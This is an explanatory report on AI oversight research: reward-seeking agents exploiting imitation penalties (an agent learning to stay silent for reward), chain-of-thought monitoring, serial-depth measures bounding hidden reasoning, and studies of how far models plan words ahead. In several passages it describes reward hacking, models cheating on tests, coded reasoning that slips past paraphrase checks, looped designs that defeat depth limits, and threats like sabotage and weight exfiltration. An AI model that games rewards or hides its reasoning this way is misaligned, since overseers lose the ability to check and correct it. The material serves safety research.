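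If the base model were the trusted person, this penalty would protect against anything the person would never do, because any such action would carry an infinite penalty. But the base model is a learned imitation, and even a close imitation can give some probability to things the person would never do. Suppose a clerk never sends customer data to outsiders, but the imitator would do so once in 1,000 times. A trained model that behaves the same way as the imitator has zero divergence from it, even though its divergence from the clerk is infinite.

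Cohen and colleagues prove that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this gap. They consider an ideal imitator that assigns some weight to every computable model of the person, with shorter programs starting at higher weights. Take any of these models and write a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The two have made the same predictions about everything the person has done, so the data can't favour either. The variant is longer by only

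Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the reward, E is the event, vξ is a number the search for a strategy needs as input, and d is a small constant. The variant therefore keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. If Δ were 20, an invented figure, that fraction would be about one in a million. With that value, an agent could wait for the event and then pursue reward without restraint, using about 20 bits, or 14 nats, over its entire lifetime.

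This bound doesn't depend on how trustworthy the person is or how long the agent runs. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the bound extraordinarily slowly. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which they argue is plausible when an agent could get it by seizing control of its own reward. The result also applies to an ideal form of reasoning that no computer can carry out.

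Cohen and colleagues therefore tried a smaller version on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. The agent used much of the allowed divergence in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior with moderate success.

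A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly say nothing to a student even that often. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than its distance from the base model suggested. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, so a low average divergence per token is little reassurance. The evidence is thin because it comes from six agents in one artificial task. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that earning the most reward was not what made the silent strategy simple, so the experiment leaves one step of the theory untested.

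They propose using the cautious learner from the 2022 theorem on imitation as the base model. That learner deliberately underestimates the probability of every action, so a model that stays close to it is at least as close to the person, as long as the correct model remains on the learner's shortlist. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

The silent teacher didn't need a long planning horizon. Training strengthened whatever had earned reward over many conversations, so the strategy ended up in the weights, and the teacher could follow it one token at a time. Keeping its hidden planning as short as a person's would not have prevented this. The agent in the theorem has a harder task, because it has to find its strategy after an event that nobody has seen before. How much of this it could do without writing anything down depends on how much it can compute between readable tokens.

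## The view that the limit on hidden computation is what matters

People could oversee a system that thinks in ways no person does, provided that it can't reason for long without writing down its intermediate results. Researchers who hold this view ask developers to keep a model's hidden computation short rather than make it humanlike, so that any long piece of reasoning has to pass through text that a person or another AI system can check. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, made the case for this in July 2025. Since then, researchers at Google DeepMind and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have tried to quantify "short".

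### Why long reasoning has to appear in text

Suppose a problem takes 1,000 operations, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a transformer with 64 layers can do one operation per layer. The model can do at most 64 in one pass through its layers. Moving on to the next token doesn't by itself raise this limit, because a result computed at layer 40 of the earlier token can be used only from layer 41 upwards, which leaves 24 layers. To use all 64 layers again, the model has to write the result as a token and read it back in at the first layer. It therefore needs at least 16 passes and has to write down at least 15 intermediate results (author's own arithmetic).

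Korbak and colleagues call the general version of this the externalized reasoning property. On sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the transformer's architecture, while the second depends on how developers train it.

They also distinguish what a model needs to write from what it tends to write. Models that cheat in tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought, but nobody knows how often they needed to write them in order to cheat. If a model could have done the same thing silently, the monitor caught it only because the model was in the habit of writing out its reasoning. Training that rewards shorter reasoning could remove that habit, as could a model's awareness that someone reads its reasoning, but neither would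 remove the need to write on tasks that take more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform.

The argument therefore applies only to harms that take long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights off a company's servers. Sheffield and colleagues add that a model might consider many strategies in parallel, but would eventually have to develop and revise one of them, which takes sequential steps. Other harms take hardly any reasoning. An agent authorized to make payments can do serious damage with a single bad decision, and Korbak and colleagues expect more such cases as people trust AI systems with more important tasks.

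AI companies have taken up the argument through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites the argument and recommends that developers treat monitorability as a key metric when they decide what to build and release.

### Counting the longest unreadable path

The number of layers is a rough guide to how much a model can do between tokens, but "layer" is a loose term. Engineers might disagree, for example, about whether a normalisation operation is its own layer or part of the next one. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, published in March 2026, Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind use a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They represent a network's calculation as a circuit of simple operations called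 gates. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number.

The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would also be the time the calculation took. It therefore counts work that has to happen in sequence and ignores work that can happen side by side. The depth of a network that computes a function f is

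depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P)),

where C can be any circuit that computes f, as long as its size grows only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this size limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for any network.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

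- In the first hidden layer, each unit does one multiplication and one ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies (1), adds four products in two rounds of pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of the hidden layers would add one round of addition in each of two places, raising the total only to 11 (author's own arithmetic). Adding layers increases depth more than widening them does.

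Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't cross any point people can read. In a standard language model the tokens are readable, so the count starts again at every token. A model that writes for hours therefore has the same opaque serial depth as a single run of its network on the longest text it accepts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on circuit depth for Google's openly available Gemma 3 models, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is probably infeasible. The smallest model, with about a billion parameters, has a bound of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens it reads. At its maximum of 32,768 tokens, the bound is 4,490, and doubling the text would add 8. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, has a bound of 11,662. Calculating a bound by hand can take several hours, so they also released a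 program that takes seconds and gives bounds about 28% higher.

They used the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model that uses a similar number of parameters per token, and they concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and the Gemma model has 48, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap (author's arithmetic).

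The differences between architectures are much larger. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the hidden state and R the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Route the unreadable path can take | Growth in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers once | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the text | (L + T) × log D |
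| Continuous latent reasoning | Up through all the layers again at each hidden step | L × R × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory made of hidden states | Through earlier sessions as well | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network updates a hidden state from one token to the next, so with 64 layers and 131,072 tokens its path can have 131,136 stages, while a transformer's has 64. This count can overstate the real depth, which is defined by the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Sheffield and colleagues point out that some recurrent designs, such as Mamba, can do the same calculation largely in parallel, and they count these as only moderately deeper than transformers. No such shortcut is known for continuous latent reasoning, as in Meta's COCONUT method, where the model feeds its final hidden state back into its first layer in place of a written token.

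Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. They point to a result about Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes choices over time by specifying a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and the rewards along the way. Planning means finding the best action for every situation. An ordinary computer can do this in reasonable time, but under widely believed conjectures, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can do it in general.

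This is planning in the sense of choosing actions, which has little to do with preparing a rhyme a line ahead. The result also describes how the hardest cases grow, so it doesn't give the problem size at which a model with a depth of 5,000 would fail. A model might still find a good enough plan using rules of thumb, or recall one from its training data.

### Why written words count as readable

This measure depends on which points count as readable. One method Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest for deciding this is to test the text directly. For example, researchers can give a model a task involving a hidden fact that they know, such as which hint the model received, and check whether a monitor can recover that fact from the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier check, in which a language model rates how legible the reasoning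 is and how much of it the text covers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think checks on how the text looks are too weak to certify that it is readable.

The other way is to ask what training optimised the text for. A model predicts human writing best if it uses words with the meanings people give them, and Korbak and colleagues call the resulting tendency a natural-language prior. The visible-reasoning argument relies on this kind of imitation, which is a much weaker likeness than cognitive emulation needs. It requires the model's words to mean what ours mean, however alien the computation between them is.

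A model's intermediate outputs may be readable without explaining why the model produced them. Text diffusion models, for example, draft many tokens at once and then revise the whole draft in rounds. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why. A chain of thought usually does give reasons, because people give reasons when they write out their reasoning, and models have learned to write the same way. Opaque serial depth doesn't measure whether the text gives reasons. By the DeepMind definition, a text diffusion model that passes on only its drafts has no more opaque serial depth than one run of its network, even if nobody can follow how it gets from one draft to the next.

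Later training can weaken the natural-language prior. When developers reward a model for correct answers, its chain of thought has to be useful to the model but doesn't have to stay clear to people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged in March 2026 that this pressure was still weaker than the pressure from the original training, but they warned that scaling up the later training could change that. They suggest testing for such a change by paraphrasing the model's reasoning. If the model then does worse, it may have been using something in the text that people don't see.

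A drop in performance can have harmless causes, such as the loss of words that express doubt. The test could also miss hidden reasoning, as Sheffield and colleagues describe. If the paraphrasing is only occasional, a model could reason in code for a long stretch and then state the result plainly. The paraphrase would destroy the coded steps but keep their conclusion.

### NLS depth

These tests need a trained model, and by then the developer has already spent the money. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a figure that developers could settle in advance from the architecture, the training method and the way they intend to run the system. Their version, NLS depth, uses a fixed rule for readable points:

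- The model must have learned to produce its outputs at that point by imitating material that people understand, which can include code, images and audio as well as text.
- It must output only tokens whose meanings it learned in that way, apart from a few with a known function, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- Developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

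They add that training must not pass correction signals backwards through the tokens, because this would tune the tokens to suit the next run of the network rather than a human reader.

The rule is deliberately lenient. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable and the depth doesn't change. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because no developer could know in advance whether the text will become gibberish. They also hope that keeping text legible will be easier if models have little room to reason outside it.

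The two papers can classify the same design in opposite ways. Some researchers let a model pass on a probability-weighted blend of several candidate tokens instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the blends as readable, since they consist of ordinary tokens and the training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues count them as unreadable, because the human text the model learned from contained no such blends. If a model reasons this way for 1,000 steps, the choice of rule changes its opaque serial depth by a factor of about 1,000.

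For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the number of values in a hidden state, S the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from addition, since adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. Each layer has four large sums whose size depends on d, and one that runs over the text. The 17 is made up of 7 for a smaller sum inside the attention operation, 2 because one of the four large sums is four times as wide as d, and 8 for everything else.

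A model with 64 layers, a width of 5,120 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 5,504. The base-2 logarithm of 5,120 rounds up to 13 and that of 131,072 is 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, and 64 × 86 = 5,504. Halving the text would reduce the depth by 64. Running all the layers twice before each token, as a looped transformer can, would double the original depth to 11,008. If the model fed its hidden states back for 1,000 steps without writing anything readable, the depth would be about 5.5 million (author's own arithmetic).

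These figures are not comparable with the DeepMind ones, because the two papers count gates differently. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can replace several simpler ones. They put the smallest Gemma 3 model at 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 for the same network. The difference is proportionally larger for the small network with a DeepMind depth of 9. Its NLS depth would be 1 (author's own calculation), because it turns one number into another, which a single gate of the more powerful kind can do. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore suggests that companies that keep their architectures secret report depth as a multiple of an openly available model's depth, with both calculated in the same way.

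Used this way, the measure is good at detecting large changes. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. If computing power for training continues to grow fivefold a year, they expect depth to rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. A switch to hidden reasoning could multiply depth by a thousand at once.

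Looped transformers are harder to classify, because a developer could split the same total depth into fewer layers and more loops. A forum post, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, describes a looped design in which a small number of loops per token doesn't limit the total depth. To save memory, the network keeps only some of the information that attention needs from earlier tokens. If it runs ten loops but has space to store five, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The first loop at the next token can then read the sixth loop's result, so the chain of computation can grow longer with every token. The written text might be filler while the real reasoning ran through the stored states. Sheffield and colleagues agree that in such a design the depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text. A developer's assurance about depth, like the one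 OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra, therefore means little unless it covers the whole text, not just one token.

### A ceiling on hidden reasoning, not a record of it

A model's depth limits how long a chain of hidden reasoning could be, but this limit doesn't show that the model uses any of that length. Calculating the limit requires only the architecture, so an untrained network with random weights has the same limit as the trained model.

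Two models with equal depth can therefore differ greatly in what they compute without writing it down. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with models that wrote out their working. For 12 × 34, such a model writes the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. They then removed the working from the training examples a little at a time, starting from the front, and kept training until nothing was left between the question and the answer. After this, GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without writing the 246 tokens of working that such a problem takes. The same model trained on answers alone got only 29% of four-digit problems right and none of the nine-digit ones.

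This training worked less well on other tasks. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, silently solved 51% of a set of school mathematics problems after the training. It solved 38% when Deng and colleagues trained it on answers alone, and 68% when it wrote out its working. Microsoft's Phi-3 gained little, rising from 28% to 31%, compared with 74% with written working. GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to do all the steps silently for eleven-digit numbers.

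Folding leaves NLS depth unchanged, as Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge. The network has the same layers and its tokens keep their meanings, so its NLS depth is the same with 246 tokens of visible working as with none. Methods that replace written steps with hidden ones and feed each hidden state back into the network do change NLS depth. Researchers are still improving those methods too, and *SIM-CoT* (2025), for instance, describes a way to make them more stable by supervising each hidden step during training.

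Multiplication doesn't need much serial reasoning, so the multiplication result doesn't refute the argument that long serial reasoning has to appear in text. A circuit can multiply two numbers in a depth that grows only with the logarithm of their length. The model also wrote the answer one digit at a time, lowest digit first, so it could use each digit to work out the next. But the result shows that a long chain of thought isn't evidence that the model needed to write it. Whether it needed to depends on the depth of the shallowest circuit for the task, which nobody knows for most of the tasks that people worry about.

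Folding can also make a model more like a person. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), an earlier paper on the technique, compares it to the way people who have absorbed a concept skip explicit reasoning and go straight to the conclusion. An experienced bookkeeper, for example, sees that an invoice is wrong before putting the reason into words. A model that copied this would imitate the human process more closely but show less of its reasoning, so a developer who wants both process imitation and visible reasoning will sometimes have to choose between them.

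Depth can also mislead in the other direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has an unusually high NLS depth. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a long series of normalisation steps, and each series adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. But these steps work on only 16 numbers at a time and use nothing the model learned in training, so they can't carry out any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues concede that the high value reflects a flaw in their definition. The flaw may not explain all of it, because they also report that the longest path is only 25% shorter without these steps. That would leave a depth of at least 9,150, well above the 5,504 of the 64-layer example (author's own arithmetic). They suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

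Depth doesn't measure work done in parallel. If many agents exchanged hidden states instead of text, the group could do far more unreadable work than a single agent, with little increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable tokens.

Some people doubt that text is the right thing to protect. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing*, a forum post, argues that written reasoning will stop being reliable as models grow, and that hidden reasoning may prove easier to interpret because a single hidden state holds a whole thought. The post acknowledges that the best public models of this kind were about the size of GPT-2 at the time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a later Google DeepMind study, examines a text diffusion model that passes hidden states along with its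 drafts. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers argue that they can often work out what those states encode. But the researchers warn that other architectures or training methods, including large amounts of reinforcement learning, might make hidden states much harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues expect interpretability methods to become less effective as models grow, and expect models that can reason at length in hidden states to be harder to interpret than today's, because they may learn to follow several lines of thought at once. The evidence so far is too thin to justify giving up readable text in exchange for better interpretability tools.

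A limit on depth would also leave open how much a model can do within it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists things developers still have to establish, including that models can't cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone. A depth figure can't establish that, so Redwood Research suggests that companies also measure what their models can do without writing out any reasoning.

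## Do language models plan words further ahead than speakers do?

Conjecture and Yudkowsky expect language models to work quite unlike people. Kulveit expects the two to work alike wherever reproducing the human process is the most efficient way to predict its results. We can compare these expectations with evidence on word planning, which psychologists have been measuring in speakers for about fifty years.

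### How far ahead speakers plan

Slips of the tongue provided some of the first measurements of how far ahead speakers plan. In the 1970s the psychologist Merrill Garrett studied errors in which two words swap places, such as "this spring has a seat in it" for "this seat has a spring in it". "Spring" comes out three words early, so the speaker must already have selected it when "seat" was due. Swapped words usually belong to the same clause but often to different phrases. When sounds swap, as in "heft lemisphere" for "left hemisphere", the words are usually neighbours. Speakers therefore seem to choose words up to about a clause ahead and work out their sounds shortly before saying them.

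Other evidence comes from how long people take to start talking. Mark Smith and Linda Wheeldon (1999) timed people as they described moving pictures. People took longer to begin "The dog and the kite move above the house" than "The dog moves above the kite and the house", although the two sentences are equally long and name the same things. A speaker who prepared only the first word, or who always prepared the whole sentence, should start both equally fast. The delay suggests that people prepared more of the first phrase than of the rest before speaking.

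Speakers also plan less far ahead under time pressure. Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, had people say the answers to sums in sentences such as "The answer is fifty-eight". Without a deadline, a harder sum delayed the start but didn't slow the speech that followed, so people had apparently finished the sum before speaking. With a deadline, a harder sum both delayed the start and slowed the speech, so people had begun talking while they were still calculating.

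Estimates of how far ahead speakers choose their words usually range from about one word to about one clause, depending on the task and the speaker. (The clause about the seat has seven words.) A speaker may know the gist of a story long before choosing the words for it.

### A rhyme seven words ahead

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku through a transcoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal computation as features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although "rabbit" is the seventh word of the new line. Maar and colleagues recount that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before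 the rhyme changed too, so the planned word had been shaping them.

The researchers also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one position after another. As Jacopin (2026) summarises in *Planning or Improvisation?*, the ending changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made Haiku end its line with that word 70% of the time.

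That figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers inserted, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems, and they couldn't tell whether the transcoder had missed the rest or Haiku had sometimes written without planning ahead. Both Haiku and the transcoder belong to Anthropic, so outsiders have had to look for the same behaviour in other models.

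### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The sentence about the accountant requires much less foresight than a couplet, but many models still get it wrong. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an" (this report's tally), and gave them to Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Every model was right in more than 80% of the cases that needed "a", but this is little evidence of foresight, since a model that always wrote "a" would score 100%. In the cases that needed "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were always wrong, the middle sizes did better, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

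The smaller models made mistakes even when they could work out the answer. In a second task, they read that there were 5 dogs and that 4 of them left, and had to complete "Now there". They wrote "are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but they didn't use its result to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planned word influences the article by deleting the features that represented the word. This made the correct article less likely, but only when it was "an". In cases where a model had failed, they multiplied the same features by five, which made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Those models seem to have the mechanism but don't activate it reliably, since they had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded.

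Planning features, such as one for "accountant", influence the choice of "an" mostly through later features, such as those for saying "an". When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. This looks more like the model using a plan than like the "accountant" feature happening to favour "an" directly.

Fluent English speakers hardly ever say "a accountant", so on this task Qwen-3 models below 14 billion parameters are less reliable than people at looking two words ahead.

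### Why two studies of couplets disagree

For a longer test, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had the models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers then suppressed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words leading up to it also changed.

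Backward planning also requires the new words to fit the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then let the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often with either line. They concluded that Qwen-3 plans forward in couplets but shows no strong backward planning.

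Their analysis of the mechanism supports this. The rhyme has little effect on how the model writes most of the second line. A few tokens before the end, features that signal an approaching line ending activate, and attention then retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line. When the researchers strengthened those features early in the line, the rhyme came more than two tokens early. This resembles a person writing most of a line before looking for a rhyme.

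Maar and colleagues concluded more generously that implicit planning is universal among language models and present from 1 billion parameters up. They tested 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler tool than a transcoder. To make a model rhyme with "pain" instead of "sick", they averaged its hidden states over many lines of each kind and subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the hidden state at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the natural one. For example, after a line about "reddish brick", Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters would normally write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "pain", it wrote "sun and rain" instead of "every trick".

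Maar and colleagues also test whether the new words fit. They take the second line by itself, remove its last word, and ask the model to supply one. Since the first line is gone, only the rest of the second line can suggest the rhyme. All 23 models supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, and they did so nearly as often for lines written under steering as for ordinary ones.

So both papers test for fit, but under different conditions. In an invented example, a model given only "And stood for years, enduring sun and" supplies a rhyme for "pain" 30% of the time, compared with 2% after an unrelated line. The line passes Maar and colleagues' test. If the first line is then restored and the model is steered towards the same rhyme, it might produce that rhyme 40% of the time whether the second line ends in "sun and" or in "every". The line then fails Hanna and Ameisen's test, which detects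 only help beyond what the steering already provides, whereas Maar and colleagues' test detects any help the line gives.

A model can pass the easier test by preparing just before the rhyme, because only the last word is missing. In that example, "Sun and" already makes "rain" likely, and a model could settle on "sun and rain" three words from the end. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in a minority of their couplets, where a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Maar and colleagues traced the plan in Gemma 2 to two attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, and these usually affected the choice of words only towards the end of the line. The influence can begin earlier, though. In one couplet from Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, steering changed the most likely word right after the opening "Now". On the whole, the two studies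 are consistent if most of these models prepare a short phrase that ends in the rhyme, and seldom the whole line.

### A stored plan or a second look

The last word of the first line is the cue for the rhyme, so changing the hidden state there could predictably change the rhyme even if that state held no plan, though Maar and colleagues reason that it could not. Someone who misheard "brick" as "pain" would end the next line on "rain" even if they didn't think about the rhyme until the last moment. Steering on the last word worked in every model Maar and colleagues tested, typically in the lower layers, where the hidden state is still close to the word itself.

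The line break is a better place to look for planning because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have computed or copied any rhyme information found there. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to steering at that position.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the same question in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They ran a model on two versions of a couplet, with the first line ending in either "fright" or "fear", and copied the hidden state at a chosen token from one run into the other. In Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, copying the state at the line break made the model use the other rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer. The model's rhyme depended on the state at the first line's last word until about layer 30 of 62, and on the state at the line break after that. Five attention heads moved nearly all of the information between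 the two positions.

No other model behaved like this. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when Ma and Rui copied the states at all layers at once.

| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Probes could nevertheless detect the upcoming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, which continued to use the rhyme word itself. Each model was tested on only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too wide for the small sample to explain.

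Jacopin looked for Haiku's behaviour in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. Steering at the line break made the injected word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme six words later did not change. Jacopin then copied the whole hidden state at the line break, at every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the finding holds, not a refutation, since the models are far smaller than Haiku and the available transcoders much coarser.

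Size alone evidently doesn't produce a stored plan, since Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters has one and Llama with 70 billion does not. A model may need a stored plan less than a person does. A speaker who has settled on an ending must keep it in memory while saying the rest. A transformer can look back at "fright" with perfect accuracy every time it writes a token, so the word can influence the whole line without the model storing a chosen ending. Whether to call that planning is partly a matter of definition, but a search for human-style storage could miss a model that reaches the same result by rereading.

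### The same distance in words

Most of these studies measure distance in tokens, and most of the long distances come from verse. The next table converts the main results from tokens to words. The conversions are the author's own and assume about four tokens to three words in general prose.

| Who, and in what task | Distance in words | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers in ordinary sentences | About one word to a clause | Slips and start times |
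| Qwen-3 14B before "an accountant" | Two | Deleting and boosting features |
| Qwen-3 14B in stories ("in the night") | About three, in few cases | Steering |
| Three open models on general text | Less than about six | Probes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku in the carrot couplet | Seven | Suppressing and injecting features |
| Gemma 3 27B in couplets | Seven or eight | Copying hidden states |

None of these experiments shows a model planning particular words further ahead than speakers do. The longest planning distance is about one clause, which is at the upper end of the human range, and the results from prose are well within that range.

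However, the couplets can't show how far ahead a model is able to plan. The rhyme comes at the end of the line, so an eight-word line can reveal a plan of at most eight words. A verse form in which the rhyme returned three lines later could reveal longer plans.

Researchers also hold people and models to different standards of evidence. When a speaker swaps two words by mistake, the error shows that the later word was ready early. It doesn't show that the word was shaping the ones before it, which is what Hanna and Ameisen require of a model. By the looser standard, models would show planning more often, since probes often find a coming rhyme that the model makes little use of. Casual conversation is also a poor comparison for a model writing verse. The fairest comparison would be with people who improvise couplets aloud, and they too presumably have an ending in mind before they reach it.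 Poets who write on paper are a less fair comparison because they can work backwards from the rhyme or cross the line out.

Models may not prepare the same things as speakers. The speech errors Garrett studied suggest that speakers select words well ahead and fill in the sounds later. In couplets, the models maintain a planned sound more easily than a planned word. Maar and colleagues tried to make two Gemma models end a line on "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. Steering changed the chosen word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in the 9-billion-parameter model and 50 in the 27-billion-parameter one, less than when any word with the right sound counted. The researchers suspect that planning for a specific word appears at larger model sizes than planning for a sound, and Haiku's planning of "rabbit" would fit that. But rhyming depends on sound, so human poets may well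 begin with the sound too.

### Far ahead in some tasks and hardly at all in others

Models may plan far ahead in a few practised tasks and very little elsewhere, rather than planning further than people overall. Some support comes from probes that Ma and Rui trained to predict upcoming tokens in general text. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and by eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The same kind of probe did far better in couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away. The probes were simple and trained on only 1,000 passages, so they may have missed information about the eighth token in prose, but the result does show that couplets are a special case.

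Interventions in prose support the same conclusion. Hanna and Ameisen took features that seemed to plan a word in verse and strengthened them to steer models as they continued children's stories. They counted an output as a success if the word appeared, the text stayed coherent, and the preceding words had changed to fit it. For example, steering towards "dream" produced "had a recurring dream". At best, 10% of outputs met all three conditions. Larger models adapted the preceding words more often, but strong steering frequently produced the word without any preparation.

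Another of their experiments shows how easily a probe can make a model seem to plan. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when they replaced the hidden states at that token with those from a different story, the animal changed to the other story's in fewer than 10% of cases. The sentences the models wrote gave little sign of planning either. One described a "small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many animals.

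The mechanisms also vary. Maar and colleagues report that the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma 2 contribute little when it answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning they found as piecemeal, with separate circuits for separate tasks. Their models did much worse at choosing between Spanish "el" and "la" than between "a" and "an", although the two tasks have the same form. No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. Qwen-3's weaker Spanish probably explains some of this. A person who had learned to plan for articles in general might transfer more of the skill between languages.

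The main evidence for broader planning comes from question answering. Maar and colleagues steered models from one answer to another, for example from "eye" to "heart", and in all 23 models the article before the noun also shifted in the right direction. The best place to steer was usually the last word of the question, so the objection about changing the cue applies here as well. It is harder to explain away one result from Gemma 3 with that objection. They asked the model how many keys were left when 4 of 7 were lost, and steered it from the answer 3 towards 1. It wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead, it never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have changed which number the model was going to write, and not just the verb.

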